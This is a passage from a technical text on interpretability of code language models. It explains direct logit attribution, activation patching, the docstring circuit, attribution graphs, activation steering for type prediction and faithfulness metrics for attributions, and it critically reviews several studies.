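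Positive and negative contributions to a prediction can cancel, which makes it hard to say how many components matter. If the positive parts add up to 8 and the negative parts to −7, the total magnitude is 15 but the net is only 1. Accounting for 90% of the prediction then means reaching 13.5 by magnitude or 0.9 by net. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, counted single MLP units and single channels of attention heads in 18 models. The count for one prediction was 3,000 to 200,000 by magnitude but only dozens by net. The lower count follows partly from the definition, since a few large positive parts can quickly reach a small net. A separate test supports it better. In a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture, keeping eight components at the predicting position and zeroing the others there still produced the same token. Eight random components never did so in 115 predictions. The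 test left earlier positions intact, so these eight components are not the whole computation.

The method's name also causes confusion, because *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) uses "Direct Logit Attribution" for a different procedure, which knocks out components one at a time. The paper finds that circuits built from that procedure's ranking need almost all the components, but this result does not apply to the sum derived here.

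### Splitting a head by source position

A head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to, so its part of the logit difference splits further:

$$o_h \cdot d = \sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}\, (v_j W_O \cdot d)$$

Head A's 1.6 might consist of 1.3 from `files` in the definition, 0.4 from the comma after `size` and −0.1 from `last`. Unlike attention weights and weighted lengths, these numbers can be positive or negative and measure only what affects the choice of name. They also largely correct for attention sinks. Chen and colleagues found that in the GPT-2 Small heads that copy a name to the output, the vector from the first position had a cosine similarity of only 0.08 with the head's output, compared with 0.93 for the vector from the copied name.

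Adding these numbers over all heads gives every position a score, in the same format as an input attribution. However, each score measures the contribution of the vector at that position, which may hold information from other tokens. For example, an earlier head may have added information about `size` to the vector at the comma, which received the 0.4. The MLP layers also distort the scores because they read only the vector at the final `param`. Their contributions all count towards that position, even when they process information from the definition.

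*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) instead divides the final vector among the original input tokens, and describes the division as exact for virtually all contemporary transformers. Contributions that add up exactly still don't determine how to divide credit between two tokens that interact, as the product examples for integrated gradients showed.

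### When a later layer erases a contribution

Suppose an early head adds 2 to the logit difference, and a head two layers later reads this contribution and writes its negative. Direct logit attribution gives the early head +2 and the later head −2. The total is right, but the early head gets credit for an effect that never reaches the output. Removing the early head would leave the logit difference unchanged, because the later head would then have nothing to cancel. The later head's −2 is equally misleading, because it suggests that the head works against predicting `files`.

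Elhage and colleagues had suggested that models might clear used information from the residual stream to make room for more. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case in gelu-4l, a four-layer model trained on web text and Python. For the output $b$ of a head and a later vector $a$ in the residual stream, they calculated

$$PR(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

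which is 1 if the stream still contains the whole output and 0 if nothing is left. With layers numbered from 0, the output of one head in layer 0 stayed near 1 until the attention step in layer 2, where it fell to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91 percent of it. When the researchers subtracted the early head's output from what these heads read as values, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The six heads were therefore responding to that output, and did not just happen to write the opposite.

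Direct logit attribution was misleading as a result. The early head's score and the erasing heads' scores had a correlation of −0.70 across the model's top two predictions at each position in 30 text samples. On average, the erasing heads cancelled 61 percent of the early head's apparent contribution.

One of the study's four test prompts is Python code in which the model has to name a method. After `class MyClass:` and an indented `def`, the model predicted `__`, which begins names such as `__init__`, ahead of `get`. The early head had a substantial score in favour of `__`. Janiak and colleagues then recalculated that head's score after feeding it each of 300 unrelated texts. The scores of other high-scoring heads changed a great deal, but the early head's score hardly changed, so it was favouring `__` regardless of its input rather than in response to the method definition.

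The demonstration concerns one head in a small model, so it does not show how common erasure is in large code models. The researchers recommend averaging over prompts with different right answers and checking the scores with activation patching. Swapping `files` and `last` in the definition, as in the bias test for the logit lens, would produce a suitable pair of prompts. If the analyst scores the right name against the wrong one in both versions, a head that always favors `files` by the same amount averages about zero.

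### Closing brackets in CodeLlama

Miller, Rai and Yao (2025) divided predictions this way for the 32-layer CodeLlama-7b in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*. They studied predictions of closing brackets rather than identifiers. Each of the 168 prompts contained a short comment and an unfinished line such as `print(str(str(12`, which needed two, three or four closing brackets. Each group of brackets is a single token in CodeLlama's vocabulary, and the foil was the token with one fewer bracket. The model answered 88 percent of the prompts correctly.

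Attention contributed as much as the MLP layers or more. Counting layers from 0, the attention steps that most raised the right token's score relative to the foil's were in layers 27 and 30 when two brackets were missing, and in layers 30 and 31 when three or four were missing. A few heads produced most of this effect. Head 0 in layer 30 and head 24 in layer 27 both attended mainly to the innermost unclosed call. Head 0 raised the right token's relative score in all three versions of the task, but head 24 raised it when two brackets were missing and lowered it when three or four were.

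Miller and colleagues conclude that head 24 always promotes two brackets. This fits the three-bracket task, where the foil is two brackets, but does not fully explain the four-bracket task, where the foil is three. Promoting only the two-bracket token would not change the difference between the three- and four-bracket tokens, so the head must also promote three brackets over four.

The study did not switch off either head. The four layers after layer 27 could cancel what head 24 writes, and the model completed every four-bracket prompt correctly despite that head's negative score. The design would suit names well because a head that favours the last argument, for instance, would help in some prompts and hurt in others, so a study with only one kind of prompt could easily misjudge it.

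### Contributions that sum in probability

Direct logit attribution divides a logit, and because softmax is not linear, the parts do not translate into parts of a probability. *IG-Lens* (2026) divides the probability among layers. It applies integrated gradients to the path from one layer's vector to the next, with the model's final normalisation, output matrix and softmax as the function. If $f(x^l)$ is the probability that the logit lens gives the target after layer $l$, completeness means that the layer's contribution is

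$$IG_l = f(x^l) - f(x^{l-1})$$

When an analyst adds up these contributions, all the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final probability minus that of the chosen baseline.

The formula also shows that subtracting neighbouring rows of a logit-lens table gives the same numbers. In the eight-layer table for the running example, layers 5 to 8 would contribute 0.056, 0.27, 0.29 and 0.08 respectively to the probability of `files`. *IG-Lens* criticises logit-lens probabilities because they are biased and do not add up, and subtraction fixes only the second problem.

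The published code checks on every run that the contributions add up to the total change in probability. In its faster mode, the two agree to within about 0.0001. This check confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that a layer caused the change attributed to it. According to the documentation, the method measures "readout, not routing", so when an early layer helps by changing what a later layer writes, the effect is attributed to the later layer. The recommended alternative for effects that pass through later layers is a decomposition in the style of direct logit attribution, but that method also leaves them out.

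### Tracing credit back through the network

Unpack, the method that Chen and colleagues introduce, does follow indirect effects. It starts from the parts that direct logit attribution assigns and passes each one back:

1. It divides a head's part among the positions the head attended to.
2. It divides each position's share among the earlier components that fed the head's query, key and value.
3. It divides an MLP layer's part among the layer's units, and then among the earlier components that activated them.
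4. It repeats these steps until all the credit reaches the input embeddings.

The researchers tested Unpack on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Alice". In GPT-2 Small, the best version gave "Alice" the highest score in 97 of 100 prompts. Versions that followed only the keys did so in at most 21.

Another test is closer to the problem of a name that occurs twice. For the wrong answer, "Bob", the first "Bob" received 22 percent of the positive credit and the second received 7 percent. In control sentences without a repeated name, a name received 24 percent of the credit for predicting itself and 9 percent for predicting an unrelated name. The second "Bob" scored no higher than an unrelated name, which matches earlier findings that the model uses the repetition to suppress that name. The first occurrence also scored higher than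 the second in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Unpack can in principle correct for erasure by passing the later head's −2 back to the early head, but the tested versions always assign one third of the credit each to the query, key and value. If the early head affects only the value, it would get back only about −0.67, so its score would fall from 2 to about 1.33 instead of to the correct value of zero.

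*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) passes the direction $d$ backwards instead of the credit. At each layer, the method adjusts the direction for what that layer would do to a vector passing through, using linear approximations and fixed weights for the different pathways. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the adjusted direction at its depth. Scoring every component takes one forward and one backward pass.

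The paper's experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct zeroed the top-ranked heads and MLP units and, separately, kept only those. For factual completions, the paper's method had a combined score of 123.5, compared with 92.8 for ranking heads by the size of their activations. Scores can exceed 100 because a few components alone can give the right token a higher probability than the full model does. On sentences like the one about Alice and Bob, ranking by activation size scored higher, 92.9 to 86.9, which contradicts the paper's claim to the highest faithfulness on both tasks.

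The scores also correlated at 0.80 with the effects that activation patching measured for all 1,024 heads, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. On a set of long passages, the method took 129 seconds and patching took 5,371, which makes the method a good way to choose which heads to patch. However, Jantsch and colleagues note that because it explains a single logit, it misses heads that help by suppressing competing tokens. Starting from the direction for `files` minus `last` should include heads that lower the logit for `last`. The main tests of both methods used English text, not code.

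### Attribution graphs

An MLP layer may help predict a name in one prompt and a comma in another. An attribution graph divides the layer into features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable pattern. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such graphs for code that Gemma-2-2B-it generated.

The features come from a transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates an MLP layer while activating only a few features at a time. Putting a transcoder in place of every MLP layer gives the replacement model. Because the imitation is imperfect, the MLP's true output $m$ includes an error term $\epsilon$:

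$$m = \sum_k f_k\, w_k + b + \epsilon$$

Here $f_k$ is the activation of feature $k$, $w_k$ is the vector it writes, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose an MLP layer adds 1.0 to the logit difference between `files` and `last`, and its features account for 0.7. The graph then has an error node that contributes the other 0.3. With this node, the replacement model gives the same output as the original on this prompt. But the error is a fixed number copied from the original run, so the graph can't trace the 0.3 back to any input token, and the two models may disagree if the prompt changes.

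The graph's other nodes are the input embeddings and the output logits. An edge measures how much one node adds to another when attention weights and normalisation scales are held fixed. The graph therefore can't show why a head attends to `files`, and neither can CP-LRP.

He and colleagues drew one graph for each line of generated code and trained a classifier to predict from the graph's shape whether the line was correct. One of the classifier's inputs was the ratio of the error nodes' influence to the features' influence. They interpret a high ratio as a sign of unreliable reasoning, but a transcoder that imitates the model badly on that kind of code would also raise it.

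The table shows AUROC, the chance that the classifier rates a random wrong line as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50.

| Language | Trained on the same language | Trained on another language | Best method without graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.9 | 53.2 to 55.4 | 51.4 |
| Java | 68.1 | 58.7 to 62.2 | 57.5 |
| C++ | 72.2 | 57.1 to 59.3 | 59.1 |

The researchers describe the transfer between languages as robust, but most of the advantage disappears. The classifier may also have partly learned how far down the program a line was. GPT-4o labeled the lines and was told to mark the first logical error and every line after it as wrong, so wrong lines tend to come later in a program. Later lines have more preceding text, so their graphs probably have more active features, and the number of active features was one of the classifier's inputs.

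The study is of limited use for explaining names because it instructed GPT-4o to ignore variable and function names. It also skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, and most source files are longer than that.

Changing a model's internal features gives more direct evidence that a graph can identify something the output depends on. In a binary search, the model wrote `high = mid`, which can cause an endless loop. The researchers found a feature in the middle layers that seemed responsible and set it to zero, after which the model wrote `high = mid - 1`. They present this one case in detail and give no success rate, so it is unclear how often such a repair would work.

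## Testing a claimed dependence by changing activations

Activation patching replaces a vector inside the model with the corresponding vector from another prompt and measures how the output changes. Editing the text of a prompt can show that a prediction depends on a word. Patching can also show at which layers and positions the model holds information about that word, and which heads move it. The result only concerns the difference between the two prompts, so most of the effort goes into choosing a good pair.

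### One patch, step by step

Suppose an analyst wants to know where the model keeps the information that `size` is the last documented name in the running example.

1. Run the model on the original prompt, called the clean prompt, and record the logit of `files` minus the logit of `last`.
2. Replace `size` in the docstring with `item`. Run the model on this corrupted prompt, record the same logit difference and save every internal vector.
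3. Run the clean prompt again, but at one layer and position, insert the vector saved from the corrupted run.
4. Let the later layers compute from there, and record the new logit difference.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every layer and position.

If $D$ is the logit difference, the effect of one patch is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

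In the invented figures used earlier, the clean prompt gives 1.0 and the corrupted prompt gives −1.0. If patching the vector at the final `param` after the second layer gives −0.8, the effect is $1.8 / 2.0 = 0.9$, which means that replacing this one vector produces 90 percent of the change produced by replacing the word.

Because of the causal mask, positions before the edited word have identical vectors in both runs, so patching them can't change the output. An effect of zero at `files` in the definition therefore doesn't show that the model doesn't use `files`. To test that, the analyst needs a second corrupted prompt in which `files` itself is different.

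The two prompts must also line up token by token. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how language models handle drug names, kept only sets of prompts in which the names had the same number of tokens and the full prompts did too. It also required that altering the name lower the model's probability by more than 0.1. The second condition makes sense for identifiers too, because the formula above divides by the difference between the two prompts and gives meaningless values when that difference is close to zero.

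### What to replace, and with what

The analyst can patch the whole residual stream at a position to see where information is, or the output of a single head to see what moved it there. A patched head output reaches every later layer that reads it, but a finer method changes only the input to one chosen later component.

Instead of a vector from another prompt, some researchers use zeros, random noise or an average over many prompts as the replacement. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that zeros and noise can push the model far outside its normal range. A vector from a similar prompt removes only the information that differs between the prompts. Suppose a head always signals that an argument name comes next. Setting its output to zero removes that signal, but patching in its output from another docstring leaves it in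 place. Like a foil, patching from a similar prompt therefore separates why the model chose this name from why it predicted a name at all.

They also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. Small changes in method often made the same set of heads look much better or worse. A patching result is hard to interpret unless the analyst states which vectors they replaced, at which positions, with what values and in which direction.

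### Why the direction matters

Inserting corrupted vectors into a clean run is called noising, and inserting clean vectors into a corrupted run is called denoising. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains with a small example why the two methods can give different results. Suppose heads A and B both carry information about `size`, and the output is 1 if the model predicts `files` and 0 otherwise.

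| Patch | Both heads needed | Either head suffices | Each head adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A in the clean run | 1 falls to 0 | Stays at 1 | 1 falls to 0.5 |
| Restore A in the corrupted run | Stays at 0 | 0 rises to 1 | 0 rises to 0.5 |

When the model needs both heads A and B, corrupting either one breaks the prediction, but restoring only one doesn't help because the other is still corrupted. When either head is enough, restoring A recovers the prediction, but corrupting A has no effect because B still supplies the information. Noising therefore misses heads that can replace each other, and denoising misses heads that only work together. Like noising, occlusion misses inputs that can replace each other, so it scored two occurrences of `files` zero when either was enough.

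*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes combining the results of corrupting heads and restoring them. This is better than using either alone, but patching one head at a time can still miss a head that matters. Suppose the prediction requires either heads A and B together or head C alone. Corrupting A changes nothing because C still works, and restoring A changes nothing because B is still corrupted. Only patching several heads at once would show that A matters.

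### The docstring circuit

Heimersheim and Janiak's 2023 study, one of the seven in that comparison, is the most detailed account of how a model completes a prompt like the running example. The model has four layers of attention heads and no MLP layers, and its training data included ordinary text and Python. It predicted the right argument name in about 75 percent of prompts. In this literature, a circuit is a small set of components that together produce most of a given behaviour.

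The researchers were fairly certain that, to some degree, the model both looked up the last documented name in the definition and counted the `:param` lines. To isolate the lookup, they added more arguments to the definition. Take this definition, with the docstring unchanged:

```python
def f(self, oil, load, size, files, last, crew):
```

Counting would now give `size`, the third argument after `self`. Choosing the earliest undocumented name would give `oil`. Only the lookup still gives `files`. On such prompts, the model's accuracy fell to 56 percent, and the average logit difference between the right name and the highest-scoring wrong one was only 0.5.

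They filled 50 prompts with random words so that associations between particular names would not determine the results. They then corrupted the prompts in three ways and patched the corrupted vectors into clean runs. The table uses the names from the running example. Layers and heads are numbered from 0, so head 3.6 is the seventh head of the last layer.

| Words replaced | Where the information mattered | Heads that moved it |
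|---|---|---|
| `files` in the definition | At `files` until layer 3, then at the final `param` | 3.0 and 3.6 |
| `load` and `size` in the definition | At `size` until layer 1, mainly at the comma after it until layer 2, at `files` until layer 3, then at the final `param` | 1.4, then 2.0, then 3.0 and 3.6 |
| `load` and `size` in the docstring | At `size` until layer 1, then at the final `param` | 1.4 |

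With the first corruption, patching the vector at `files` destroyed the prediction at every point before the last layer. After that layer, only patching the vector at the final `param` did, so something in the last layer must have copied the name from `files` to `param`. Patching individual heads identified heads 3.0 and 3.6 as the ones that copy it.

The other two corruptions show how these heads find the right argument. Replacing `load` in the definition made little difference, and replacing it in the docstring made none, so the model relied mainly on `size`. By the last layer, the vector at `files` encoded that `size` comes before it, and the vector at the final `param` encoded that `size` was the last name documented. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use this shared information to attend to `files`, then copy `files` to the output. The integrated gradients table could suggest this match between two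 occurrences of a name but not establish it.

### Attention to a comma can be use of a name

In layer 2, head 2.0 attends strongly from `files` to the comma before it. The model was using the name `size`, which head 1.4 had copied to the comma one layer earlier, although an attention map would suggest that it was using the punctuation. The comma was the same in both prompts, and its vector differed only because `size` had changed, yet patching that vector still harmed the prediction. The vector at `size` almost certainly still contained the name, but the later layers mostly took it from the comma.

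A study that sorts attention weights by token type would count this weight as attention to punctuation. The same could happen with any bracket or line break that follows a name, so an analyst should patch these positions before dismissing the attention they receive.

Heads 3.0 and 3.6 are also easy to overlook in the attention maps, even though they produce the answer. From the final `param`, both heads attend to all the arguments in the definition and give the right one only about twice the weight of each of the others. In the example above, if the other five arguments had equal weights, `files` would receive $2/7$, or 29 percent, of the weight on arguments.

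### One head with two jobs

Head 1.4 appears twice in the table and does something different each time. At the comma in the definition, it attends to the name just before the comma. At the final `param`, it attends to the docstring's `size`, the token that followed the previous `param`. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token.

To see what determines the head's behavior, the researchers gave the model short prompts of unrelated words in which the same special token appeared before and after three random words. When that token was `param`, the head behaved like an induction head. When it was a comma, the head attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. For most other words, it attended only to the first position, as an idle head does. However, the head seemed to switch to induction at a comma that followed a default value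 such as `size=None`, so the current token does not fully explain its behavior.

A follow-up analysis classified about 5 million rows of this head's attention, from 5,000 training texts, and found more patterns. One links an indented new line to an earlier one with deeper indentation. Forcing the head to attend only to the first position, at the one token where each pattern mattered, reduced correct predictions. They fell from 93 to 25 percent on prompts that called for induction, from 100 to 4 percent on prompts that called for the indentation pattern, and from 100 to 80 percent on prompts where the head attends to the preceding tokens. Labelling the head from one kind of prompt would have missed most of these patterns.

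### How complete the circuit is

To test the whole account, Heimersheim and Janiak kept eight heads and patched all the others with corrupted outputs. The patched model predicted the right argument 42 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the full model and 17 percent by chance. The eight heads therefore recovered 25 of the 39 percentage points by which the full model beats chance. Keeping three more heads raised accuracy to 58 percent.

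A circuit can match the full model's accuracy and still be incomplete, because it may leave out both helpful and harmful heads. Removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy from 56 to 72 percent, so some of its heads were lowering it. Miller and his co-authors retested this circuit and found that its score, too, varied with the method.

Patching also can't find a head whose output is the same in both prompts. The main experiments missed two of the eight heads, 0.2 and 0.4, for this reason. Head 0.2 copies information from a `param` marker to the name after it, and none of the three corruptions changed a `param`, so the researchers needed an additional experiment to find it. Head 0.4 supplies positional information that helps head 1.4 attend more to the latest docstring line than to the one before.

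The choice of replacement word also caused a problem when the researchers replaced `param` with `arg`. They hadn't realised that the model treats `param` specially, so the edit changed more than the spelling. They concluded that a replacement should be the same kind of word as the original. A suitable replacement for `size` would be another argument name, but not `self`, because the model treats it differently.

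The main limitation is that this is a tiny research model with no MLP layers. The circuit shows that a transformer can complete a docstring this way, but a large code model may well use other heads or a different procedure.

### Do heads with the right attention pattern matter?

The docstring study found heads by patching and then read their attention. To save time, an analyst may instead choose heads because their attention looks right. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested how well this works in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

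For each of four tasks, Xu selected heads by their attention pattern, replaced their outputs with an average over many prompts and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, Xu switched off the same number of heads chosen at random from the same layers, and repeated this for ten random choices. One task was to complete sentences like the earlier one in which Bob gives a drink to Alice. The table shows the effect of switching off the five heads that most favoured the right name ("Alice") over the other. Changes are in percentage points, and the last column gives the mean and standard deviation for random heads.

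| Model | Accuracy before | Change, chosen heads | Change, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | +7 | +2.7 ± 4.0 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |

The chosen heads clearly mattered in OLMoE. In OLMo, the result of removing them was within one standard deviation of the result for random heads, and Pythia did slightly better without them. Pythia depended most on a group of heads that attend to the previous token, and its accuracy fell by 82 points without that group.

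Another task is closer to looking up a variable's value. The model reads where two people live and must name the city of one of them. In Pythia, switching off the five heads that attended most selectively to the right city raised accuracy from 49.0 to 86.4 percent, while switching off random heads lowered it by 7.6 points. Four of the five were mainly attention sinks, and Xu thinks their output was interfering with the answer. Switching off five heads chosen the same way, but with the sinks excluded, lowered accuracy by 16.2 points.

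Leaving out attention sinks doesn't always solve the problem. In OLMo, all five chosen heads were attention sinks, and switching them off lowered accuracy by 26.6 points. Switching off the best five heads that weren't sinks had almost no effect. Xu recommends switching off each head separately as well as the group, and adds that the separate effects roughly sum to the group's. Both tests are necessary because the effects don't sum this way in Xu's own results for Pythia. Removing each of the five heads alone raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points, which would add up to at least 65 points, but removing all five raised it by only 37.4.

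The random controls are especially useful for early layers. On a task in which OLMo had to continue a sequence, such as days of the week, switching off five chosen heads in the first layer lowered accuracy by about 81 points. Switching off five random heads from the same layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average, because removing almost anything from that layer does a lot of damage. The 81-point drop alone is therefore not decisive evidence that the task depends on the chosen heads in particular.

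An intervention can also have an effect that barely changes accuracy. In OLMoE, switching off heads that attend to the wrong name in the sentences about Alice and Bob left accuracy almost unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. For a predicted identifier, measuring the logit difference between the name and its foil would reveal such heads even if the top prediction stayed the same.

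Xu's study shows that one can't assume the heads found in one model play the same role in another. Xu also concludes that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model share the same main group of heads at a comparable strength. I think this is too strong, because in the city task the previous-token heads had the largest effect in both OLMo (32 points) and OLMoE (38 points). The study tested a single trained copy of each model and included no code.

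### Following a value through a program

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, come closer to code. They trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on artificial programs of 17 lines. Each line but the last sets a variable to a digit or to another variable. A shortened program might look like this:

```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
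#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of `z`, so the answer is 8. The programs also contain irrelevant assignments, and the chain from the variable to its digit has up to four steps. The trained model gave the correct value for more than 99.9 percent of new programs.

In the patching experiment, the researchers changed the digit at the start of the chain, for example from 8 to 3, and inserted vectors from the changed program's run into the original run. A patch succeeded if the model then answered 3. The successful patches followed the chain from the right-hand side of one assignment to the right-hand side of the next. Heads 6.5 and 7.7 were important for the first step, heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 for the next two, and three heads in layer 11 moved the digit to the output.

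But when the answer was on the first line and the chain had at least two steps, the digit moved straight to the final colon in an early layer. The model learned this shortcut earlier in training, when it could answer only 56 percent of the programs and often just gave the digit from the first line. It kept the shortcut after learning the general method. An analyst who tested only programs with the answer on the first line would have mistaken the shortcut for the way the model follows variables. With real code, an analyst can guard against this mistake by moving the definition of a name to different places in the file before drawing a conclusion from a patch.

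The researchers did not fully map the general route either. In four-step chains, they could not trace the digit past the second assignment. The model also learned only these programs, which use single letters as names and digits as answers, so one cannot look up the corresponding heads in a production model.

### What a patched vector contains

Patching a whole vector moves everything it contains, so a successful patch doesn't show which part of the vector mattered. For example, PatchLens, a browser tool by Lincroft and colleagues, shows a logit-lens table for each of two prompts. When the user drags a cell from one table to the other, the tool patches the whole vector behind that cell.

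Their example uses Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and two unfinished sentences, one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, each ending just before the city's name. At layer 20, the lens decoded the vector at "Tower" with "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. When the researchers moved this vector to the last token of "Colosseum", the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

The vector probably identified the Eiffel Tower, and later layers could have derived the city from that when the prompt required one. A reader who looked only at the top token would have expected the vector to supply a country. Similarly, a cell in a code model that decodes to `size` might supply whatever comes after `size`.

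Lincroft and colleagues write that the patch shows the output depended on the tokens the user read in the cell. The patch doesn't test that, because it transfers the whole vector, not just the part that decodes to "France" or "Paris". They are right to limit the claim in other ways, because one patch covers only one layer, one position and one pair of prompts, and the same information may exist elsewhere.

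Wu and colleagues patched only parts of their model's vectors. They first found 10 directions that best predicted the digit on a line and, separately, 26 that best predicted the variable's name. They then swapped the parts of the vectors along those directions between two programs. The swaps had the intended effect in 92 percent of cases for digits and 87 percent for names. This is strong evidence that the model stores a variable's name and its value separately, which patching whole vectors could not have shown.

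### Steering a model towards the right type

Activation steering adds a vector to the residual stream instead of replacing the existing activations. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) used it on five models that had to fill in a missing type in Python or TypeScript code.

They started with programs for which a model predicted the right type, then renamed variables or types, or removed other type annotations, until the prediction failed. None of the edits changed what the program does. In one Python file, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the prediction from `dict` to `Repository`, a type the model made up. The original prediction evidently depended on the word "config".

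For each layer $l$, they subtracted the vector for the edited program $p^-$ from the vector for the original $p^+$, both taken at the last token before the missing type, and averaged over hundreds of pairs:

$$v_l = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(x^l(p_i^+) - x^l(p_i^-)\big)$$

They then added these vectors to five neighbouring layers while the model completed other edited programs that it had previously got wrong. Steering worked best in the later middle layers. In TypeScript, it corrected 50 to 60 percent of the errors when all kinds of edits were mixed and up to 80 percent when only types had been renamed. Random vectors did far worse. Vectors from Python programs worked nearly as well on TypeScript as TypeScript's own, and vice versa.

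Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a robust way of predicting types, but that unusual names can stop it from working. The test sets support part of this conclusion. Each contained 100 programs, and no type was the right answer for more than four of them, so a vector that only promoted one type could have corrected at most 4 percent. The information about which type was right must therefore have come from the program itself.

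The vector is the average difference in activations between programs with ordinary names and programs with strange ones, so it may make the later layers process the code as more familiar rather than switch on anything specific to types. All the test programs were ones the model had got wrong, so the results can't show how many correct predictions the vector would spoil. Steering shows only that a change to the activations can produce the right type, not that the model makes the same change itself when it predicts a type correctly.

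Steering was also less effective when the model's wrong answer still passed the type checker, such as `dict` instead of the more precise `Config`. Across models and edits, the share of errors that steering corrected correlated at −0.69 with the share of wrong answers that passed the type checker.

*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* had less success in steering the role that variables play in generated programs. In one selected case, adding a feature's direction turned a function that just returned 0 into a working search for the most common item. In another, it turned a correct check for whether one string contains another into a comparison with a loop index, and the program failed two of the three tests it had passed before. Steering often produced the intended role, but it had no clear overall advantage over random directions when the researchers counted only changes that came with passing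 tests.

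## Measuring whether an attribution is faithful

Activation patching tests one claimed dependence at a time. To judge a whole attribution table, researchers usually remove the highest-scoring tokens and measure how far the model's score for the target falls. Several metrics work this way, and they often rank different attribution methods first. Results are easier to interpret when the test has a known answer, though such tests are harder to build.

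### Four common metrics

Let $F(x)$ be the target for the full prompt and $T_k$ the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. The two simplest metrics are

$$\text{comprehensiveness}_k = F(x) - F(x \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency}_k = F(x) - F(T_k)$$

Comprehensiveness is high if removing the top tokens lowers the target value. Sufficiency is low if those tokens alone nearly reproduce the original value, so a lower sufficiency score is better, despite its name.

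In the integrated gradients table for the running example, `files` in the definition and `size` in the docstring have the highest signed sums, while the final `:param` and `files` have the highest norms. The next table evaluates both rankings with $k = 2$. The target is the logit of `files` minus the logit of `last`, and all the numbers are invented.

| | Signed sum | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Target, full prompt | 1.0 | 1.0 |
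| Target without the top two | −1.7 | −0.9 |
| Target with only the top two | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| **Comprehensiveness** | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| **Sufficiency** | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The signed sum scores better on comprehensiveness, and the norm scores better on sufficiency. The norm does well on sufficiency because its two tokens indicate that an argument name comes next and supply only one candidate. That doesn't explain how the model chooses the name when `last` is also present.

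A deletion curve removes the top token, then the top two, and so on. Its usual summary is the average fall over $K$ steps:

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[F(x) - F(x \setminus T_k)\big]$$

If the drops after removing one, two and three tokens are 1.2, 2.7 and 2.9, the average drop is about 2.27. An insertion curve starts from an empty prompt and adds the top tokens back.

These metrics use only the order of the scores. Infidelity also tests their size. It changes random sets of tokens, marked by $m_i = 1$, and compares the real fall in the target with the fall that the scores predict:

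$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_m\Big[\Big(\sum_i m_i S_i - \big(F(x) - F(x_m)\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

For example, the docstring's `size` has a score of 0.60, but replacing it with `item` lowers the target by 2.0. That edit contributes an error of $(0.6 - 2.0)^2 = 1.96$, partly because the score uses a zero baseline and the edit uses another name. Infidelity also depends on scale, so attention weights, which sum to one, can have high infidelity even if they rank the tokens correctly.

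### When removal breaks the program

All four metrics run the model on damaged prompts. Sufficiency damages them the most because it may leave only `files` and `size`, and no training file looks like that. A large fall in the target's score may then show only that the model handles fragments badly.

Removing tokens from code can also break its syntax, so a table that ranks brackets and commas highly may score well on comprehensiveness only because removing them makes the code invalid. Using a logit difference as the target reduces this problem. Removing the final `:param` causes another problem, because the model must then predict from a different position, where an argument name may not belong.

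Replacing names with other names keeps the syntax valid, but this works only for names. Another remedy is to retrain the model on inputs without the top features and measure how much its accuracy falls. Zhou, Booth and colleagues object in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) that the retrained model may reach the same accuracy by using other features. The test would then wrongly suggest that the original model did not use the removed ones.

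### Judging deletion by deletion

Comprehensiveness with $k = 1$ is the occlusion score of the token a method ranks first. No method can beat occlusion on this metric if the metric and occlusion remove tokens in the same way, because occlusion always ranks the token with the highest score first.

The same problem affects other methods based on removal, such as Value Zeroing, which zeroes a token's representation and measures the effect. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) notes that Value Zeroing should in theory set the upper limit for deletion tests that measure changes in probability. The paper's own deletion test instead measured how often the predicted class changed, and Value Zeroing still ranked first of nine methods with Llama and second with Mistral.

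An attribution method can do well on a deletion test and still be wrong about the model. Zhou and colleagues point out that when either of two features is enough for a prediction, a deletion test counts whichever one is removed first as useless. Testing with a different edit from the one that produced the scores makes the test less circular, but removing one token at a time would still miss this case.

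### Comparing methods at equal retained information

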